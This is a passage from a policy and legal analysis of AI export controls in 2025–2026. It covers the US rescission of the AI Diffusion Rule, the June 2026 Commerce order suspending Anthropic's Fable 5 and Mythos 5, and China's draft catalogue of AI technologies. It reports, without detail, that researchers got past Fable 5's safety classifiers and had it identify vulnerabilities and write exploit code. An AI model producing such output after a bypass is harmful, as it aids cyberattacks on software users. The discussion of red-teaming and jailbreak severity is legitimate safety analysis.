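BIS published the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date. A press release cannot remove a regulation, though many accounts treat this one as the end of the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) says more carefully that the department had "initiated" a rescission. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement.

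The formal rescission took another 18 months, during which 4E091 stayed on the control list, although officials had said they would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance. The entry was still on the list when BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but it would not have covered foreigners who used a model without receiving its weights.

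BIS relied on narrower measures in the meantime. On the day it announced the rescission, it also warned exporters that end-use controls could apply to chips used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says the result was more checks for exporters but also more room to cooperate with countries the rule would have limited.

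In January 2026, BIS relaxed its review of H200 sales to China. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS was becoming more willing to allow some chip sales to China, but it was also paying more attention to who used the chips over a network.

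### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed 4E091, the claim over foreign-made weights, the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the authorisation for validated data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts remain: an exception for chip manufacturing and storage, and the worldwide application of American law to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

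The replacement rule is about computing power. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" in this rule where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The announcement also says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

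The licence requirement for chips applies if an exporter knows that a data centre gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed state more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 750 H100s. A company counts even if only its ultimate parent is based there. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers many ordinary commercial services as well as the training of frontier models. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

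Several provisions make the threshold hard to avoid. A company cannot stay below it by splitting its computing among data centres that work together as one. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after importing its chips may need a licence for the change of use, and those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get one. If a data centre refuses to explain how it checks its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation, which makes exporters responsible for customers they may never deal with.

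The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates now faces a licence requirement too, except for transactions among approved companies. Most countries in the old middle group are better off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule because they no longer face a national limit. The countries on the new list have lost that advantage, and BIS says it may add more countries to it.

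The November rule governs remote access to chips, not to models. It applies if a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, but it does not require a licence for the same company to open an account with an American chatbot. The boundary is less clear for a data centre that hosts a model developer with Chinese customers. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the chip control can apply where the data centre's customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries). The licence would still be for the chips, but a data centre might ask the developer to drop its Chinese customers to avoid needing one.

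### What law remained over models

After November 2026 the control list had no entry for the weights of frontier models. Holland & Knight's account, dated 1 December, describes the removal of 4E091 and mentions no replacement control on models. The general end-use controls remained, so a developer could still need a licence to send weights to a foreign weapons programme or to Chinese military intelligence.

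BIS also kept the power to write to individual companies, which it had used against Anthropic in June. According to WilmerHale, the November rule added a similar provision, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence to send "specified" items to certain people or places. Because the rule is about chips and related technology, the new provision may add little to BIS's power over models.

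The AI Diffusion Rule quoted the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which calls for controls to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". In January 2025 a bank in Warsaw could read that its API access to American models would not change, even though Poland was in the middle group. By December 2026 the grouping no longer affected the bank, but there was no published rule on when the American government might cut off its access.

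## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the American government cut foreigners off from running AI models for the first time, in a letter to Anthropic. The letter covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order offering developers a voluntary way to show new models to the government.

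### Project Glasswing and the executive order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic itself restricted access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq about the government's new approach to AI. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes the company's stated aim, "to secure the world's most critical software". The programme also had foreign partners.

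The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), proposed something similar but gave the government a role. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

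BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed a government preview of up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. American models have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so a 90-day wait could have used up more than two-fifths of that lead. Thirty days is about a seventh of it, and a developer loses less if the government's preview overlaps with the company's own testing.

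The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary process. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, who had no role in that part of the May draft. When Anthropic launched its models on 9 June, the process did not yet exist.

Anthropic accepted government control in principle. It says it had worked with officials for weeks on the approach behind the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 10 June calling for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". This was two days before the government blocked the company's models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI research that could make the other risks grow faster. Amodei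 also wanted the government to have the power to block a model that failed.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different guardrails. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

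In the weeks before the launch, the American government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round these guardrails. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports, and therefore Anthropic's foreign employees. It had no end date and, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes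 Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, would last until BIS sent another letter.

In theory Anthropic could apply for licences through the usual online system, but applying for each customer is feasible for an exporter of machine tools, not for a company serving hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also could not block only foreign users, because the law depends on citizenship and residence status, and an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it switched both models off for all customers.

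Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law-firm article on Mondaq. If it can separate users by nationality, American customers would keep their access under a similar order. They would then have less reason to complain, and foreign customers would lose some of their most effective allies in Washington.

The order had a serious effect on employees, though critics have overstated it. It affected engineers on temporary work visas, some of whom might have helped fix the problem that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. But many people born abroad have become citizens or hold green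 cards, so they do not count as foreign persons.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts the order with earlier is-informed letters about chips, which covered particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners worldwide and a product that had not been subject to export controls until that evening.

### How the government withdrew the controls

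Senior Anthropic technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The export controls on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it has fewer guardrails. This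 makes sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the government knew who would be using it.

The second letter also changed the test for access from a person's nationality, as it had been on 12 June, to whether their employer was approved in the annex. An Indian engineer at an approved American power company could now use Mythos 5, while an American engineer at an unlisted power company could not.

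Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. He thus attributed the withdrawal to a change in risk and conceded nothing about the department's authority. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

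| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved American organisations, with other partners to follow | The public |

After 30 June, the law no longer required a licence for either model. But Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Foreign partners therefore still had to wait for an informal agreement between the company and officials, which is harder to challenge than a refused licence.

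Anthropic had made two concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It had also promised to cooperate more with the government. For models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its guardrails, with Anthropic engineers to help test them. It will also share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued work the company was already doing, and Anthropic does not describe them as a condition of getting its models back.

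### The two accounts of the flaw

Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. The researchers had got past Fable 5's guardrails and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises David Sacks's account of the administration's side. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the bypass could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort when it refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on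 latest AI models*). The letter itself had a different emphasis. According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

Anthropic replied on the day of the letter that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with this kind of flaw, no developer could release a new model.

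By 30 June Anthropic had tested this claim. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including its own smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that this bypass added little to what attackers already had, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the test. Anthropic's first statement had also described the vulnerabilities without mentioning the exploit code.

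The government has disclosed less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not share the view that Fable 5 was poorly protected when it was released, though they may have reached this conclusion only after the order.

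The letter also looks much more reasonable if officials first asked for a fix and Anthropic refused. Neither of Anthropic's statements addresses this part of Sacks's account. On 18 June, four members of the House, from both parties, wrote to ask Lutnick when the department had first raised its concerns, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to act on them. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

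Officials have a good argument for the suspension, however serious this bypass was. Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities behind its guardrails, and Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day. Officials who have just heard of a bypass cannot know how much further it goes. A suspension gives experts time to find out, and the government can reverse it. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model with strong offensive abilities could do real damage if its guardrails failed, and that using export controls could be justifiable.

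But this is an argument for suspending the model for everyone. An export control does not apply to an American criminal, who could use the same bypass as a Russian spy. The June order stopped Americans from misusing Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. He adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. CEPA, a think tank, complains that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model before launch, then disabled it with a tool meant for foreign adversaries. "Cleared" is probably too strong, since Anthropic claims only that the government took part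 in the testing, and the executive order did not create a clearance. The suspicion of a grudge also fits poorly with the White House's later request that Anthropic's main competitor hold back a model too.

There was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose to score each jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would make the next dispute easier to settle, but the companies drafting this one will also be judged by it, so officials have reason to want a scale of their own.

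### Was the order lawful?

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR is the military-intelligence control that provides for is-informed letters. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful.

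Both provisions apply only if there is an item to control. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, believe the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, the model would have to be necessary for some other item, and the letter did not identify one.

Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers could fill the gap. If Fable 5 tells a user how to operate a controlled hacking tool, its answer may count as technology, and the user has plainly received it. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that the letter named the models and didn't mention their answers. An answer also doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, and BIS has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release.

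The weights fit the definition best, but ordinary users never receive them.

Another difficulty is whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares such access with object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot easily read. A company may give object code to a foreigner in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Fable 5 users get even less, because they receive neither the weights nor any program.

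The government could reply that users can copy some of the model's abilities by distilling it. This is a real risk, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it. The essay answers that the law does not treat object code as source code merely because someone might laboriously recover the source code from it. That seems right for ordinary users, who ask a few questions and distil nothing. The government's argument would be stronger against an account that sends millions of carefully chosen questions, but the letter did not distinguish between the two.

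If access does count as a release, the government faces a further problem. The EAR exempts software that is already widely available, and Anthropic had by then given hundreds of millions of people access to Fable 5. The government would have to explain why giving them access released the model without also publishing it. It might say that publication means letting people pass something on freely, which users of a hosted model cannot do, but that comes close to admitting that those users never received the model.

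The order was easier to justify for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because they probably did receive technology, but they were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

Even if the models were items and access was an export, section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because it covers military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but they find no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on those grounds.

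The best defence of the wider ban is that spies lie about who they are, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did. A ban on users in China would not stop an agent with an account in Canada, and Section 744.22 covers diversion, the transfer of an item to someone who should not have it. But an agent can also open an account in the United States, so this defence does not explain why BIS based the ban on nationality. The same reasoning would also let BIS impose a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

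The two provisions may also require different procedures. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that licences do. That reasoning may hold for section 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not settle whether the department could use section 4817 without following the steps set out in that section.

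The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers whether the government could have used sanctions law instead. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law avoids the question of what counts as an export. But Congress has barred the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. Sanctions law also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

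### The lawsuit and the questions in Congress

Anthropic did not go to court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. The company also raised the point about informational materials.

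Legion's weakest argument, reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, was that no export control classification covers access to AI models in the cloud. This is true, but section 744.22 can apply to items that are not on the control list. The court never reached the better question of whether access involves an item at all. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models came back, as *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains. It was published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended in much the same way, with the government changing its policy before a final ruling.

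A short order is hard to test in court. Legion took 11 days to file its complaint, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. If the government always withdraws its restrictions within a few weeks, it can keep using a disputed power without a judge ever ruling on it. Congress could settle the question before the courts do. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it when the letter went out.

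The House members' twelve questions were mostly about standards. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them all the same way. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, who would decide, and whether other developers had received similar letters. They requested a reply by 26 June, which was also the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic.

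At the July hearing, members of both parties again complained. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But he expected further rules on releasing frontier models, and named the executive order of 2 June as the current framework.

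### Government-approved lists of first users

The White House also sought to limit the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, asking the company to release it first to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June announced a release to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves it unclear whether officials chose the partners, could reject them, or only received their names. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release within weeks, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

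Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended the restrictions on Anthropic to GPT-5.6. The two cases were quite different legally, because OpenAI had received a request, while Anthropic faced a licence requirement backed by penalties. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models, so it had good reason to agree. Kessler made the same connection in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

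A list of approved users has advantages over a ban on foreigners. It selects users by the work they do. It also lets the developer keep employing foreign researchers and lets companies on the list keep their foreign staff working.

The executive order says that developers may work with the government to select the trusted partners on the list, but gives no criteria beyond promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. A place on the list can be valuable to a business because it gives weeks of access to a tool that competitors lack. Officials could favour companies they like, and a company left out would struggle to prove it. The order also says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

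Foreign organisations are in an even worse position. The exemption of 26 June covered American organisations first, although Glasswing already had partners abroad. An American agency will naturally think first of American hospitals and banks. If the new model can find flaws in software that everyone uses, a foreign hospital may benefit from others' repairs, but it will have to wait to check its own systems.

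In September 2026 OpenAI at first held back only the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had tried something similar in June by giving Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners. Splitting a model this way lets most foreign customers keep the abilities they need for ordinary work. But it depends on the guardrails working, and the June order began with a dispute about whether guardrails had failed.

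The government was slow to explain how it would judge the next dispute. According to the July article on Mondaq, the government had not published the standards or definitions for the voluntary preview. Later that month, Rasser wrote that the United States still had no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models, and no proportionate remedies when it found a problem.

Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested that BIS could use 0Y521, the control list's existing holding category for items not yet classified. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know which models might need a licence. The chip rule that BIS issued in November did not do this.

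## China's draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, four months after the order against Anthropic, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a list of AI technologies that Chinese companies would need permission to export. Unlike the American letters of June, the list sets public technical thresholds. Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) contains a draft for public comment and a separate duty to register exports, which took effect the same day.

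### The draft and the registration duty

China has had a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. According to MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. They can export any other technology without a licence if they register the contract.

The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. China would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

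Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describe the additions as still proposals at the start of December. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final version in July, and the one before took almost a year. At a similar pace, the new catalogue would become final between spring and autumn 2027.

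Until then, companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, and then reports who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

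Registration is a filing and does not require approval (National Law Review, 2026). ChinaTalk (2026) finds no interim registration in any earlier revision and believes MOFCOM wants better data before it decides what to license. Within a week, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models or licensed them abroad, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ITHome's source is a social media account run by the state broadcaster, which has an interest in publicising cases that went smoothly.

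### Three tests for a restricted model

The most important entry for frontier models restricts their "core technology". This means the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model better or running it faster. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the United States used in 2025;
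- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Consider a hypothetical model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses only 100 billion of them for each token. If its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the usual estimate gives:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is about an eighth of the compute threshold, and the developer would need to train it on roughly 167 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. But the model would still be restricted, because the parameter test counts all 2.4 trillion parameters, including those that are idle for any given token.

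The example closely resembles Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Chinese developers often build models of this kind because they are short of computing power. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations and that the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters. Without the second test, the American threshold would have covered almost no Chinese models.

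A developer can easily avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. But keeping models that small may become a disadvantage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is much harder to predict. It relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms, which the draft does not name. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people around the world use the model. Different rankings often disagree, and a cheap model could qualify through popularity alone. A company could also negotiate a sale while its model ranks eleventh and need a licence by the time it delivers the weights.

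### Confusion over "important data"

The annex lists training on "important data", having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking in the top ten as separate items, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Some reports wrongly combine them. The Straits Times describes a restriction on models that are trained on important data and also meet either the size or the ranking test. Under that version, a three-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages would not need a licence, but under the draft it does.

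The Chinese regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on it would be restricted whatever its size. The draft makes an exception if such data is no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data (20 billion tokens for the model above), the developer takes security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data or substantially improve core research in the field concerned. A second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that neither exception helps a model that meets any of the three tests for core technology.

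The draft prohibits exporting models that are trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and then offered as a service. The ban depends on the training data, so a leading model that used no core data would need a licence at most. This rule has also caused confusion. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says "core large models" are prohibited, which sounds like a ban on exporting China's best models.

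### What China would prohibit

The other AI technologies that China would prohibit from export are mostly for attacking or protecting the state. They include AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performing AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) built mainly for such systems. China would also prohibit the export of tools that protect its cross-border network data and recognise AI-generated media with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

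AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted instead, because defenders need it as well as attackers. Other restricted technologies include:

- the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below;
- methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips;
- voice recognition that identifies speakers;
- translation between Chinese and minority languages.

### Using, hosting and publishing a model

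MOFCOM's answers to questions about the draft, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), explain how it would treat different ways of selling a model abroad. The main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. For a restricted model, this gives the following results:

| Arrangement | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | No licence |
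| Foreigners run a "lightweight" version on their own devices | No licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A foreign customer receives the weights | Licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, automatic under the proposal |
| The weights are already public | No licence |

A Chinese company therefore needs an export licence if it copies restricted weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt to give European users a faster service, even though nobody else receives them. A licence may be harder to get if the company rents space from an American cloud company, because MOFCOM gives the developer's own cloud as its example of a lower risk. MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight", so a developer cannot yet tell how large a model it may put on a foreign customer's laptop.

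Under the draft's rule on publication, open-weight developers would need a licence before first releasing a model's weights. National Law Review notes that the exemption for public technology does not cover a first release, because the weights are not yet public when the developer applies. MOFCOM says that an automatic licence would let the export go ahead almost as soon as the company reports it. But the government could later slow or stop approvals without changing the list. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

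None of these concessions apply to prohibited technology. MOFCOM's assurance about APIs and apps mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether foreigners could have online access to a model trained on core data.

### The Manus case

The draft would also affect foreign takeovers. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. MOFCOM examined the deal, and China's economic planning agency then led a security review that forced the companies to reverse it.

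Under Announcement No. 48, a Chinese company must register before a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology, even if no file leaves the country. ChinaTalk concludes that once the catalogue is final, a deal like Meta's would need an export licence, and that Chinese law would still apply to a company that moved to Singapore.

The rule would apply only if the company's technology were on the list, for instance by meeting the thresholds for agents. It refers to technology "within China", so a start-up that developed its product after leaving China could argue that the rule does not apply. The announcement does not define a foreign "actual controller". According to National Law Review, a minority investment that leaves ownership and control unchanged would not by itself require registration.

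One advantage of the change for buyers is that they could find out about the licence before paying, whereas Meta signed first and lost the company afterwards. Founders lose more, because they can no longer assume they can move abroad and then sell to an American company.

### Why China wrote the list

MOFCOM says that the revision is routine and does not target any country, region or entity. Unlike the American rule of January 2025, the draft does not divide countries into groups. But exporters have to name the destination, and the ministry could treat licence applications differently depending on the country. It has already promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for capacity building, sharing technology and writing common rules.

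China's main public argument for the controls is about misuse. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure. This concern explains the ban on malware technology well, but not why training efficiency or popularity should make a model harder to export, or why the same announcement covers solar cells. Automatic licences for publishing weights are also a poor way to prevent misuse, because the government cannot recall published weights.

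Protecting intellectual property explains more of the list. Chip designs, cluster software and training methods are valuable to competitors and mostly harmless to anyone else. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in the first Global Times report, says that updating the catalogue stops other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. Making it easy to publish weights is compatible with this aim, because a company that publishes them can keep its training data and code secret. Chinese developers have also won many foreign users by being open. The draft lets them continue publishing weights while making it harder for a foreign company to buy what they keep secret.

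A third explanation is bargaining leverage. The Indian Express column argues that China would gain a veto over transfers "while promising not to use it". There is a precedent in the same catalogue. In August 2020 President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, MOFCOM added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue three weeks after his executive order, so a sale that included TikTok's algorithm would need Chinese approval. China has also imposed and then suspended other export controls. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended a pause in its controls on gallium and other minerals for the United States, but only until 27 January 2027.

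Models give China less leverage than minerals do. A factory that runs out of gallium has to buy more, while a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it indefinitely. China can therefore gain leverage only by withholding future models, and only if customers cannot find a good substitute. Leverage is a plausible benefit of the draft, but there is no direct evidence that it was the main aim.

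### Did the June order influence the draft?

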